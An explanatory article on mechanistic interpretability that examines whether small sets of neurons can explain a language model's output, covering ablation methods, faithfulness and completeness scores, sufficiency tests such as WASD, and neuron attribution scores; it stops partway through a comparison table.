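# Whether small sets of neurons can explain a language model's behaviour on a prompt

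## Neurons, outputs and the claim that a few neurons explain an output

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which stack dozens of layers with the same structure. Each layer contains thousands of neurons, small units that each take one numerical value at each token of the text. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how these internals produce a model's behaviour. Researchers in this field often explain an output by scoring all the neurons, keeping the few with the highest scores and describing what they respond to.

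The result can be quite convincing, but readers can easily take it to show more than the experiment supports, partly because "these neurons explain the output" can mean at least four different things. To tell these meanings apart, readers need to know what a neuron is and what researchers do to one when they test it.

### From prompt to prediction

Given the prompt "The keys to the cabinet", a competent model should continue with "are" rather than "is", because the subject is "keys", even though the nearest noun is singular. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied sentences like this in Pythia, a family of small open models. They paired each sentence with one that differs only in whether the subject is singular or plural, here "The key to the cabinet".

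The model first converts each of the five tokens into a vector, which is just a list of numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that much of the neuron research uses, the list has 4,096 entries. From then on the vector at each position works as a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. Every layer adds two terms to it. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, slightly simplified:

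*r*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ₋₁ + *a*ᵢ + *m*ᵢ

Here *r*ᵢ is the residual stream after layer *i*, *a*ᵢ is the output of that layer's attention block, and *m*ᵢ is the output of its multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, sometimes called a feed-forward network.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes how attention moves information between token positions, while the MLP block transforms the vector at each position separately. In the cabinet prompt, the model makes its prediction at the last token, "cabinet", but the word that determines the verb's form is three tokens earlier. MLP neurons alone therefore can't account for the prediction, because some part of the attention machinery has to carry "plural" to the last token. Accordingly, the small circuit that Yao and colleagues found in Pythia-1b (the subset of the model's parts they propose as the source of the behaviour) has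 18 neurons and one attention head.

After the last layer, the model turns the vector at "cabinet" into a raw score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary.

### What counts as a neuron

*Prox* (2026) gives the formula for SwiGLU, the MLP design in Llama 3 and many other recent models. For a single neuron it comes down to

*s* = (*x* · *u*) × SiLU(*x* · *g*)

where *x* is the block's input at one token, *u* and *g* are two vectors that training has fixed for this neuron, and SiLU is a function that passes large positive numbers almost unchanged and squashes large negative ones to nearly zero. The number *s* is the neuron's activation. The block multiplies it by a third fixed vector and adds the product to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, therefore interpret a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector".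 The context sets the amount (which can be negative), but the vector is the same in every prompt.

According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the 8B model has 32 layers with 14,336 of these hidden units each. That makes 458,752 neurons, and about 2.3 million activations over the five tokens of the cabinet prompt. Papers differ in which of these they count, so the size of a set of "twenty neurons" depends on the counting method. Arora and colleagues treat the same neuron at two token positions as separate items. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) looks only at the final token.

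The 4,096 coordinates of the MLP block's output in this model are distinct from its neurons. Each coordinate mixes contributions from all 14,336 hidden units. More fundamentally, no choice of output coordinates is better than another. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that one could apply a random linear transformation to a word embedding, reverse it in the weights that follow, and get an identical model. This doesn't work for the hidden activations, because the nonlinear function acts on each number separately. Elhage and colleagues call coordinates that are fixed in this way a privileged basis, and typically reserve the word "neuron" for them.

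Arora and colleagues found that circuits for subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B were about 100 times smaller when built from hidden activations than when built from MLP outputs.

### Measuring a change in the output

To measure a neuron's effect on an output, researchers need to express the output as a number. The simplest measure is the logit difference, in this case the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". The model converts logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Since the total cancels out, the logit difference equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. In the fully trained Pythia-1b, Yao and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.48 in favour of the correct verb, so the model typically gives the correct verb about 32 times the probability of the wrong one.

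The other common measure is the KL divergence, which compares whole distributions:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(*t*) log [P(*t*) / Q(*t*)]

P is the original distribution, Q is the distribution after the researcher has changed something, and the sum runs over every token *t* in the vocabulary. The result is zero when P and Q are identical and grows as they differ more.

These measures can disagree. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the model gives "are" 60%, "is" 5% and "were" 35%, and that switching off some neurons changes this to 12%, 1% and 87%. "Are" is still twelve times as probable as "is", so the logit difference hasn't changed. But the KL divergence is 0.73, and the model's top prediction is now "were". These neurons therefore help explain why the model wrote "are", but not why it chose a plural verb. The logit difference can also change sign with almost no effect on the KL divergence, if "are"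 and "is" are both very unlikely.

*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) generally recommends the logit difference, because it isn't affected by parts of the model that raise both candidates equally. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also recommends it, and adds that it can detect parts that push against the right answer. But a logit difference requires two candidates, and ordinary text has no natural alternative to each next word. Shilov and colleagues ran their tests on millions of ordinary passages and used KL divergence, counting a prediction as preserved at 0.2 or below and disrupted at 0.7 or above.

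### Switching a neuron off

"Switching off" a neuron, also called ablation, means replacing its activation with another value and running the rest of the model with that change. The choice of replacement value matters. For example, a neuron's activation at the subject might be 2.0 for "keys" and 0.4 for "key", with an average of 1.2 over a large set of similar sentences.

Zero ablation sets a neuron's activation to 0. This is simple, but Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that zero has no special meaning for an activation. A neuron whose activation is near 1.2 on every sentence contributes a steady amount that later layers may rely on. Removing that amount can ruin the prediction even if the neuron carries no information about singular and plural. It can also put the model in a state that never occurred in training.

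Mean ablation sets the neuron to its average activation, 1.2, which removes only what was specific to this prompt. The average depends on which sentences are used to compute it. Yao and colleagues average over agreement sentences built on the same template, so mean ablation keeps any signal those sentences share, such as information that a verb comes next.

The most targeted option is to use the neuron's value from another prompt. Copying in 0.4 from "The key to the cabinet" changes the neuron only in the way that switching from plural to singular does. Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend this method, partly because it keeps the model closer to its normal states, but they note that it misses parts of the model that behave the same way in both prompts. Swapping activations between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" will reveal the parts that deal with the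 person, but not the parts that make the answer a country. Similarly, a neuron that makes the model predict a verb at all would look irrelevant to "are" in the cabinet test.

Researchers can ablate the chosen neurons to see what breaks, or ablate everything else to see what the chosen neurons can do alone. In the second case, they often report a faithfulness score, which is roughly the share of the original logit difference that remains.

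### Why neurons had a bad name

For years many researchers thought single neurons were the wrong thing to study, mainly because of polysemantic neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated things. Gurnee and colleagues found many in the early layers of Pythia models, where one neuron would respond to many unrelated word sequences. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, spread over many neurons and almost perpendicular to the others. The features then interfere with each other a little, but this matters little as long as few are active at once.

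If that is right, it makes sense to look for the directions instead. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is designed to find them. It is a separately trained network that rewrites a vector of activations as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero on any given token, and then reconstructs the original from the list. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* helped to establish the method. The reconstruction is never perfect, so an explanation in terms of SAE features describes an approximation of the model, whereas neurons are part of the model itself. Researchers now disagree about how poorly neurons work as units of explanation. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative side) in one recent model have one main function. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai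 (2026) replies that larger models need more neurons per token, even if those neurons are a smaller share of the total.

### Four things "explain" can mean

Suppose someone names twenty neurons and says that they explain why the model wrote "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". That could mean any of these:

1. Changing the twenty neurons changes the output.
2. The twenty neurons reproduce this output, so that the model still prefers "are" here when the researcher ablates the other neurons.
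3. The twenty neurons produce this kind of output across the task, including on agreement sentences that played no part in choosing them.
4. A person can look at the twenty neurons and see why the model wrote "are".

The easiest thing to show about a set of neurons is that it changes the output, but this also establishes the least. Arora and colleagues gave the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B fifty questions of the type "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" By multiplying the activation of a single neuron in layer 23 by factors between 0 and 2, they could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of the fifty. This is good evidence that the neuron matters. But on the Dallas question, they identified 257 neurons using attribution scores, which estimate each neuron's contribution to the output. Changing one neuron's activation gives no reason to think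 that this neuron could produce the answer "Austin" without the others.

Yao and colleagues use a more demanding test, which they call sufficiency. They copy a set's activations from the singular sentence into the plural one and measure how far the verb preference moves towards "is", compared with the effect of changing the subject itself. A high score means the set controls the choice of verb. But the other neurons keep working normally during the test, so the score doesn't show how much the set depends on them.

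Reproducing an output means keeping the set and ablating other neurons. Shilov and colleagues did this for a group of six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that favour words starting with a vowel after "an". They kept these six and four neurons that are important on a large share of all prompts, and set the rest of the 86,016 neurons in the same six layers to zero. The median KL divergence was only 0.053, compared with 4.99 when they ablated the six instead. However, the test covered only six of the 32 layers and did not ablate attention, so most of the model was still intact. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and count a prompt as "explained" if a group accounts for the contribution of at least one layer. They found such a group for 10.3% of held-out prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline.

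Those two medians come from 8,000 prompts ending in "an", so they also bear on whether the neurons do this job across the task, which is a separate question from whether they explain one particular output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) traces the difference to two research traditions, one concerned with why a model made a particular decision and the other with how it solves a general class of problems. Success on one prompt may depend on quirks of that prompt, and a good average over a task can hide exceptions. Some of the "an" prompts were common expressions such as "to give you an", where the model would predict "example" anyway. Ablating the six vowel neurons had little effect there, so they are a poor explanation of those outputs even though they explain well what usually happens after "an".

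None of these measurements shows what the neurons are doing, and the KL divergence would still be 0.053 if nobody could interpret any of the six. In the Dallas case, Arora and colleagues picked 23 of the 257 neurons for their especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups with labels like "Texas" and "say a capital". Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer, mostly in ways that fit the labels. The resulting explanation, from Dallas to Texas to Austin, is easy to follow. But steering only shows that changing the groups changes the output, not that the 23 neurons would still produce "Austin" if someone ablated the other 234.

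## What it means for a small set to be sufficient

A set of neurons is sufficient for a behaviour if the behaviour survives when a researcher ablates the other neurons. This definition doesn't specify which other neurons the researcher ablates, what values replace their activations, or how much of the behaviour has to survive, so two papers can both report that a small set is sufficient based on quite different tests.

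### Keeping the set and removing it

Arora and colleagues evaluate a set with two scores, which they take over from earlier work on circuits. Both scores need a metric *m*, such as the logit difference averaged over many prompts. Write *m*(M) for its value in the intact model, *m*(C) for its value when only the set C keeps working, *m*(not C) for its value when the researcher ablates only C, and *m*(∅) for its value when the researcher ablates every neuron. Then:

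Faithfulness = [*m*(C) − *m*(∅)] / [*m*(M) − *m*(∅)]

Completeness = [*m*(not C) − *m*(∅)] / [*m*(M) − *m*(∅)]

An ideal set has a faithfulness score of 1 and a completeness score of 0. The name "completeness" is a bit confusing, since a lower score is better. If the set contains every neuron that matters, removing it should leave none of the behaviour.

Here is an example with made-up numbers for the cabinet sentence and others like it:

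| What keeps working | Logit difference ("are" minus "is") | Odds of "are" over "is" |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 4.0 | 55 to 1 |
| Only the set | 3.3 | 27 to 1 |
| Everything except the set | 2.9 | 18 to 1 |
| No neurons at all | 0.5 | 1.6 to 1 |

Ablating every neuron lowers the model's logit difference by 3.5 points. The set alone recovers 2.8 of them, so its faithfulness is 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.80. The other neurons recover 2.4 points without the set, so the completeness score is 2.4 / 3.5 = 0.69. Either group can therefore recover most of the lost logit difference without the other. If a paper reported only faithfulness, most readers would wrongly conclude that the set contributes 80% of these 3.5 points and the other neurons contribute the remaining 20%.

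If every neuron added a fixed amount to the logit difference, regardless of the others, the two scores would sum to 1. Here they sum to 1.49, which means that the set and its complement can each produce some of the same behaviour (redundancy, discussed below). The sum can also fall below 1, when neither group produces much of the behaviour without the other. The completeness score therefore can't be calculated from the faithfulness score alone.

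Faithfulness can also go above 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a score of 3.48 for a circuit that handles one type of garden-path sentence, in which the opening words suggest a wrong reading. The score is probably this high because the circuit leaves out many of the parts that push towards the wrong reading. Without those parts, the set looks more than sufficient, but it poorly describes how the full model processes the two readings.

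### What happens to the rest of the model

If the researcher ablates only MLP neurons, attention still runs in every layer in the case labelled "no neurons at all" in the table, and the logit difference of 0.5 comes from attention and the word embeddings. If these produced a difference of 3.0 instead, a set of neurons that raised it to 3.8 would still have a faithfulness score of 0.80, even though the set adds only 0.8 of the full model's 4.0. The score would correctly describe the set's share of the MLP neurons' total effect, but it would be misleading as a claim about where the model's preference for "are" comes from.

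Researchers sometimes also leave whole layers intact, as Shilov and colleagues did when they tested the vowel neurons. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* notes that a widely used method for building circuits from SAE features gives the circuit roughly the first quarter of the layers "for free". Each layer left intact makes it easier for a small set to pass, because some of the computation no longer has to go through the set.

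A set can also include a neuron at some token positions and not others, such as at "keys" but not at "cabinet". Keeping the neuron at all five positions would let more information through.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured how much choices like these matter. They mainly studied a circuit that earlier researchers had found in GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model, for completing sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" (the answer is "Mary"). The circuit consists of attention heads at particular token positions. When the earlier researchers mean-ablated the other heads, 87% of the logit difference remained.

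Miller and colleagues varied the test and left the circuit as it was:

- Swapping in activations from a sentence with three different names, instead of using averages, lowered the score.
- Ablating at every token position, instead of respecting the positions in the circuit, also lowered it.
- Ablating individual connections between components, instead of whole components, raised it substantially.
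- Using more sentences to compute the averages raised it too.

Ablating connections while respecting token positions gave a median score well over 100%. This version of the test most closely matches the hypothesis proposed by the researchers who discovered the circuit. If they had used it, they might have trusted their circuit less or ended up with a different one.

A circuit for sports facts in Pythia-2.8B shows why the replacement values matter so much. The model has to say whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. With everything mean-ablated, it is right about a third of the time, which is what guessing would achieve. With activations swapped in from an athlete who plays a different sport, it is right 0% of the time, and so is the circuit. The swapped activations contain evidence for a wrong answer, so the circuit has to overcome that evidence as well as produce the right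 answer. (The people who found this circuit were trying to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find everything it needs, so the 0% doesn't refute them.)

Miller and colleagues argue that no single one of these tests is the correct one. They use Tracr models, which are tiny transformers that researchers compile from a program instead of training, so that the algorithm inside is known. One of them outputs the proportion of tokens so far that are "x". It has a connection that carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. If the researcher swaps in activations from another input, the positions survive and the circuit can leave this connection out. Zero ablation destroys the positions, so the circuit has to include it. Both results are right, and which one is relevant depends on whether the researcher counts keeping track of positions as part of the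 task or as something to take as given. The same choice arises in the cabinet example about predicting a verb at all.

These circuits consist of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, but researchers who work with neurons face the same choices. Comparisons between methods may be more robust than the scores. When Arora and colleagues switched from mean ablation to zero ablation, hidden activations still gave the smallest circuits among the representations they tried.

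Whether a set is sufficient also depends on the metric. In the table, the set alone keeps the odds of "are" over "is" at 27 to 1, but a third word could still be more likely than both, as "were" was in the earlier example. The set would then be sufficient for the model to prefer "are" to "is", but not for it to write "are".

### Averages and single prompts

The formulas above take averages over prompts before dividing, so a set can get a perfect score without matching the full model's logit difference on any prompt. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4.0 on each of two prompts, and keeping only the set gives 8.0 on one and 0 on the other. The average is still 4.0, so with a baseline of zero, the faithfulness score is 1.

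Miller and colleagues found this kind of spread in the GPT-2 circuit. The scores of the middle half of the prompts covered a range of up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Scores that large can easily arise when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. If it is 0.01 in favour of the right name and the circuit's is 1.0, the circuit scores 10,000%. Because of such scores, averaging the percentages of individual prompts gave substantially higher results than dividing the circuit's average logit difference by the full model's. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual examples, and they recommend looking at the worst cases too.

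This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to explain one particular output, because then there is nothing to average over. Wu and Barez (2025), in *Query Circuits*, propose a score for this situation, which they call Normalized Deviation Faithfulness (NDF). It compares three runs on a single question: the full model, the circuit, and the full model on a "corrupted" question from which they have removed the information that matters. If *L* is the metric, then:

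NDF = 1 − min( |*L*(full) − *L*(circuit)| / |*L*(full) − *L*(corrupted)| , 1 )

The fraction is the circuit's error divided by the difference that the missing information makes to the full model. Suppose the full model gives 4.0, the corrupted question gives 0.5 and the circuit gives 3.3. The fraction is then 0.7 / 3.5 = 0.20, and the NDF is 0.80, the same as the ordinary faithfulness score. If the circuit gave 4.7 instead, ordinary faithfulness would be 1.2, but the NDF would still be 0.80, because overshooting counts as an error just as undershooting does. The NDF is always between 0 and 1.

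One of their examples, a marketing question, shows why this is useful. They scored it by subtracting the average probability of the wrong options from the probability of the right one. The full model scored −0.04, slightly disfavouring the right answer, and −0.16 on the corrupted question. The circuit scored 0.10, so it favoured the right answer. The ordinary formula gives a faithfulness of 2.15, as if the circuit had recovered the model's behaviour twice over, whereas the NDF is 0.

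Wu and Barez used this score to look for small circuits behind individual answers on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, 5,000 of 386,713 connections (1.3%) were enough for an average NDF of about 0.6. They describe this as recovering about 60% of the model's performance on a question. It means that the circuit's preference among the options typically misses the full model's by about 40% of the difference that the question itself makes, not that the circuit gets 60% of the questions right.

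The 1.3% refers to connections between attention heads and whole MLP blocks. A single connection can carry the combined output of thousands of neurons, so we can't infer from this figure how many neurons the model needs.

The corrupted question also limits what the circuit has to do. Wu and Barez replaced the text of the question with "Which is the most possible answer?" and left the options in place. The parts of the model that recognise a multiple-choice format, or that favour option A whatever the question, behave much the same in both versions. The circuit therefore doesn't need to include those parts, and only has to connect the question with the options.

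Circuits this small were also hard to find. When Wu and Barez scored the connections on the original question and kept the highest-scoring ones, they needed about 200,000, more than half of the total, to reach the same NDF. To find smaller circuits, they had GPT-4o write nine paraphrases of each question, built one circuit from the original and one from each paraphrase, tested all ten on the original question, and kept the one with the highest NDF.

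The method picks the best circuit using the same score, on the same question, that it reports, so some of the 0.6 could be luck. Luck probably doesn't account for most of it, because the best of ten circuits made of random connections had an NDF near 0.2 until the circuits had more than 50,000 connections. They also have some evidence that the score measures something real. On 32 prompts where GPT-2 small showed a strong gender bias, they switched off gender-related SAE features found in the best and the worst of the ten circuits. Switching off the features from the best circuit reduced the bias by 0.81 logits on average, compared with 0.23 for the worst. The difference also held per feature, so it isn't just that the better circuits contained more of them.

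Wu and Barez also tested the complements of their circuits, which had very low NDFs. They take this as evidence that the circuits are necessary. But complements scored low for every method, including those whose circuits didn't work. Removing many high-scoring connections seems to break the model whether or not they form the right circuit, so a low score for the complement is weak evidence that a circuit is the right one.

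### Fixing neurons while the prompt changes

A set that reproduces an answer to one exact wording might fail if someone adds "In fact," at the start. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WASD*, build this concern into their definition of sufficiency. Their explanation of an output is a rule, which is a list of neurons with a fixed activation value for each. To test a rule, they edit the prompt in various ways and force the listed neurons to their listed values each time. The rule's precision is the probability that the model still gives its original output:

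Precision = P[ output on an edited prompt, with the neurons fixed = output on the original prompt ]

The rule counts as sufficient if its precision is at least 0.9, and the aim is to find the shortest rule that qualifies. Trying every combination would take far too long, so they use a greedy search:

1. Make edited versions of the prompt and run the model on all of them, recording each neuron's activation and its estimated contribution to the output.
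2. For each neuron, take its highest recorded activation and multiply it by 6.5. This is the value the rule will assign to it.
3. Go through the neurons from the highest average contribution to the lowest. Add a neuron to the rule if this raises the precision, skip it otherwise, and stop when the precision reaches 0.9.
4. Try removing each neuron from the finished rule, and leave it out if the precision stays at 0.9 or above.

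Yu and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. For sentences from SST-2, a sentiment classification dataset, the rules contained 1.53 neurons on average and had a precision of 91.9%. For factual statements from the CounterFact dataset, they contained 2.82 neurons on average and had a precision of 92.6%. Yu and colleagues compared the rules with Circuit Tracer, a tool from Anthropic that estimates how much each unit contributes to an output. Fixing its top three units, at values they had also tuned, gave a precision of 46% on SST-2 and 48% on CounterFact. Fixing the top ten lowered precision on SST-2 to 31%.

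The search stops at 90% precision, so a precision slightly above that is roughly what one would expect if the search works at all. The shortness of the rules is more striking. It suggests that the units with the highest contributions are often the wrong ones to pick for keeping an output unchanged.

It is much less clear that the rules explain the output. The test is stricter than a faithfulness test in one way, since the rule has to work on many versions of the prompt, but easier in two others. Yu and colleagues leave the rest of the model running, so the other neurons can also contribute to the output. They also set the fixed neurons to 6.5 times the highest value they had recorded, which may be far outside these neurons' normal range. A neuron that normally gives a small push towards "positive" could determine the output once that push is 6.5 times as large. Yu and colleagues warn that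 too large a factor would turn the method into a search for the outputs that single neurons promote. They chose 6.5 because it gave a good balance between precision and size, which doesn't rule out this problem.

Their own case study illustrates the problem. They used four Chinese prompts to find a rule for Chinese output, then applied it to English prompts from CounterFact. The model continued 89.4% of them in Chinese, compared with 60.4% when they used examples in the prompt to ask for Chinese. This is an impressive way to control a model, but the model would normally have continued these prompts in English. The rule was sufficient to force an output that the model wouldn't otherwise have produced, so its sufficiency doesn't show that it is the reason when the model produces Chinese without being forced.

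Circuit Tracer works on a replacement model, in which separately trained components imitate parts of the original. Yu and colleagues call the units in these components neurons, so the figure of 1.53 neurons isn't comparable with counts of MLP neurons in other work.

### Passing the test by a different route

WASD intervenes heavily, which may explain why a rule can pass its test without reflecting how the model produces its output. It would be more worrying if a set could pass an ordinary ablation test, with a high faithfulness score and an interpretable structure, and still work differently from the model. Models that researchers designed to be easy to interpret now provide fairly direct evidence on this.

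In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing almost all weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron has just a few connections. They wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark.

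The researchers looked for a task's circuit by attaching an on/off switch to every node (a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a block reads from or writes to the residual stream). They then used optimisation to learn which switches to turn off, aiming to keep both the task error and the number of remaining nodes low. A switched-off node stays at its average activation over the training data. At equal error, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability.

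The circuit for quotation marks is easy to understand, with 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first MLP block responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, which determines the closing mark.

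Gao and colleagues supported this in two ways. They ablated the circuits and left everything else intact, which severely damaged performance. They also used their circuit for closing nested lists to predict a mistake. The circuit averages a signal for open brackets over the whole text so far, so a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The full model does make this mistake, and so do ordinary models of similar ability. I think the successful prediction is the best evidence in the paper, because it concerns the intact model on inputs that weren't used to find the circuit.

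Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test in which the researcher replaces every supposedly irrelevant activation with its value on another random input, and swaps any activations that the explanation treats as equivalent. They defend mean ablation, which is easier to pass, on the grounds that putting a model into an unusual state should harm its performance much more often than help it, so the test is unlikely to make circuits look better than they are. They also preferred it to swapping activations between paired prompts. In one task, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so swapping would miss the part of the circuit that copies the name.

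*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a February 2026 post from the Anthropic Fellows Program, challenges that defence. Its author trained new weight-sparse models on simple stories and largely reproduced the main result, that sparse models usually have smaller circuits which look interpretable. The author also found four signs that the circuits differ from the models they come from.

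A small circuit can perform a task without describing anything the model does. The first sign of this came from a nonsense version of a pronoun task. In the normal version, the model has to continue a phrase like "when Rita went home," with "she" or "he". In the nonsense version, the right answer is "when" for female names and "is" for male ones. No model would have learned to do this, yet the pruning method found circuits of about 30 nodes that did it with over 95% accuracy. The normal task needed about 10 nodes, so real behaviour is easier for the method to extract, but a circuit of 30 nodes is still small.

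Second, a circuit can lack a step that the model relies on. For example, an attention head in the full model attends from the last token to the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens. The circuit still works because the only nodes left for the head to read from respond almost only to names.

Third, a node can have a different meaning in the circuit than in the full model. One node responded negatively to female names in the circuit but positively to male names in the full model. Another distinguished questions from statements in the circuit but not in the full model. Labels based on how these nodes behaved in the circuit would have been wrong for the full model.

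The last sign concerns new prompts. In sentences of the form "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the next word should be "him", to match the first name. The search for circuits used only sentences in which the two names had opposite genders. On these sentences, a circuit can succeed by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. When both names have the same gender, only the first strategy works. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on same-gender sentences, so it can't have been relying on the second strategy. Of 100 searches with different random starting points, 77 found a circuit that did well on the original sentences. Many of these circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero when the genders matched, so they had passed the sufficiency test with a strategy that the model doesn't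 use.

Part of the explanation may be that most transformers scale their final vector to a standard size just before computing the logits. Pruning makes the vector smaller, so the model scales it up more, which turns a weak push towards the right word into a strong one. With the scaling frozen at its original values, the circuits needed many more nodes for the same performance. Freezing wasn't a reliable fix, though, because it made the circuits generalise better in a larger model but worse in a smaller one. Llama models have a similar scaling step, so small sets of neurons could benefit from the same effect.

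These results also have limits. The author used zero ablation for most of the experiments because it gave smaller circuits, but acknowledges that mean ablation, which Gao and colleagues used, might have given more faithful ones, though it needed about 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun. The models and tasks also differed from those of Gao and colleagues. The criticism applies to the pruning method, not to training models with sparse weights. It doesn't undermine the prediction about long lists, which Gao and colleagues confirmed in the full model.

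Still, the nonsense task seems to be a good answer to the argument that unusual states rarely help. That may be true when an ablation is picked at random, but an optimiser picks one from an enormous number of options because it gives the right output. In the comments on the post, a researcher who had seen similar effects elsewhere also argues that, with enough nodes to ablate, one can choose a combination whose errors cancel out to produce the desired answer. The researcher suggests ablating random or deliberately unfavourable subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, instead of all of them at once. A circuit that depends on a lucky cancellation should then fail.

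How far this applies to sets of neurons depends on how researchers choose them. The post predicts that circuits based on attribution scores will be more faithful than pruned ones, because attribution doesn't directly optimise for performance after ablation, but it doesn't test this. Arora and colleagues choose their neurons by attribution and measure faithfulness on separate sentences, so the problem should affect their results less. The WASD search and the best-of-ten method in *Query Circuits* both select for the score they then report, although they choose from far fewer options than a search over every node in a model.

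## How neurons are ranked, and whether the top ones matter

There are roughly 10⁹⁵ ways to pick twenty neurons from the 458,752 in Llama-3.1-8B, so nobody can test every set. Researchers give each neuron a score and keep the ones with the highest scores. Possible scores include how active a neuron is and how much the output changes without it. The choice of score matters because the same neuron can rank first on one and last on another.

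### Switching off one neuron at a time

The most direct approach is to ablate each neuron separately and record what happens. If *m* is the metric, such as the logit difference, and *h* is the neuron's activation on the prompt, then:

Ablation effect = *m*(neuron at *h*) − *m*(neuron at 0)

Most people who ask whether a neuron matters probably mean whether intervening on it directly changes the model's behaviour. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) treat direct intervention as the gold standard for judging scores that take less compute.

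Ablating neurons one at a time takes a separate run of the model for each neuron, or 458,752 runs for a single token position in Llama-3.1-8B. The resulting scores also don't measure the effect of ablating several neurons together. A neuron can contribute to the output and still have an ablation effect of zero if other neurons compensate for its removal (redundancy, discussed below). A complete account of *n* components would take 2ⁿ runs, one for each subset (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026, *Matryoshka attribution*).

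### Activation

The cheapest score is the size of the activation, |*h*|. A single run of the model gives it for every neuron. But some neurons have large activations on almost any text, so researchers often normalise:

Normalised activation = |*h* − average| / standard deviation

Raw activation, |*h*|, measures how active a neuron is. Normalised activation uses the neuron's average and standard deviation over a large sample of other text to measure how unusual that activity is. A third version multiplies |*h*| by the length of the neuron's output vector, which gives the size of the vector the neuron adds to the residual stream.

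None of these scores depends on which output the researcher wants to explain. A neuron gets the same score whether the researcher asks why the model rated "are" more likely than "is" or more likely than "were".

### Activation times gradient

The gradient, ∂*m*/∂*h*, is the rate at which the metric changes as the neuron's activation changes slightly. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, gives it for every neuron in one backward pass through the model. Multiplying by the activation gives the most common attribution score:

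Activation × gradient = *h* × ∂*m*/∂*h*

*Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) derives this score as an estimate of the effect of zero ablation. If the slope of *m* with respect to *h* stayed the same all the way down to zero, moving the neuron from *h* to 0 would change *m* by exactly *h* times the slope. Computing the score takes one forward and one backward pass instead of 458,752 runs.

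Shilov and colleagues use the log probability of the model's top prediction as *m* and take the absolute value of the score, so a neuron that lowers this log probability ranks as high as one that raises it by the same amount.

### Averaging the gradient

Integrated gradients drops the assumption of a constant slope. It measures the gradient at several points between zero and the actual activation and takes the average:

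Integrated gradients = *h* × (average of ∂*m*/∂*h* as the activation goes from 0 to *h*)

*Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) traces the use of this idea on neurons to a 2019 paper by Dhamdhere and colleagues. In 2022, Dai and colleagues used it to look for "knowledge neurons" that store individual facts. The legal study instead uses a single gradient, which needs only one backward pass.

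If only one neuron is scaled, integrated gradients with enough steps must equal the effect of ablating that neuron, because the average slope times the distance is the total change. But each neuron would then need several backward passes, which would take more compute than ablating it. Arora and colleagues used 10 backward passes, which can cover so many neurons only if the method scales many of them at once. The gradients then come from a model in which many neurons are partly switched off, so they may not match the effect of ablating one neuron alone.

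### An example with three neurons

Suppose three neurons affect the logit difference between "are" and "is" in the cabinet prompt (the numbers are made up):

- Neuron A has an activation of 8.0, and each unit adds 0.02 to the logit difference. Its average on other text is 7.8, with a standard deviation of 1.0.
- Neuron B has an activation of 0.4, and each unit adds 3.0. Its average is 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1.
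- Neuron C has an activation of 3.0. Each unit adds 2.0 until the activation reaches 1.0, and anything beyond that adds nothing. Its average is 2.0, with a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Score | A | B | C | Cost of scoring every neuron at one token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
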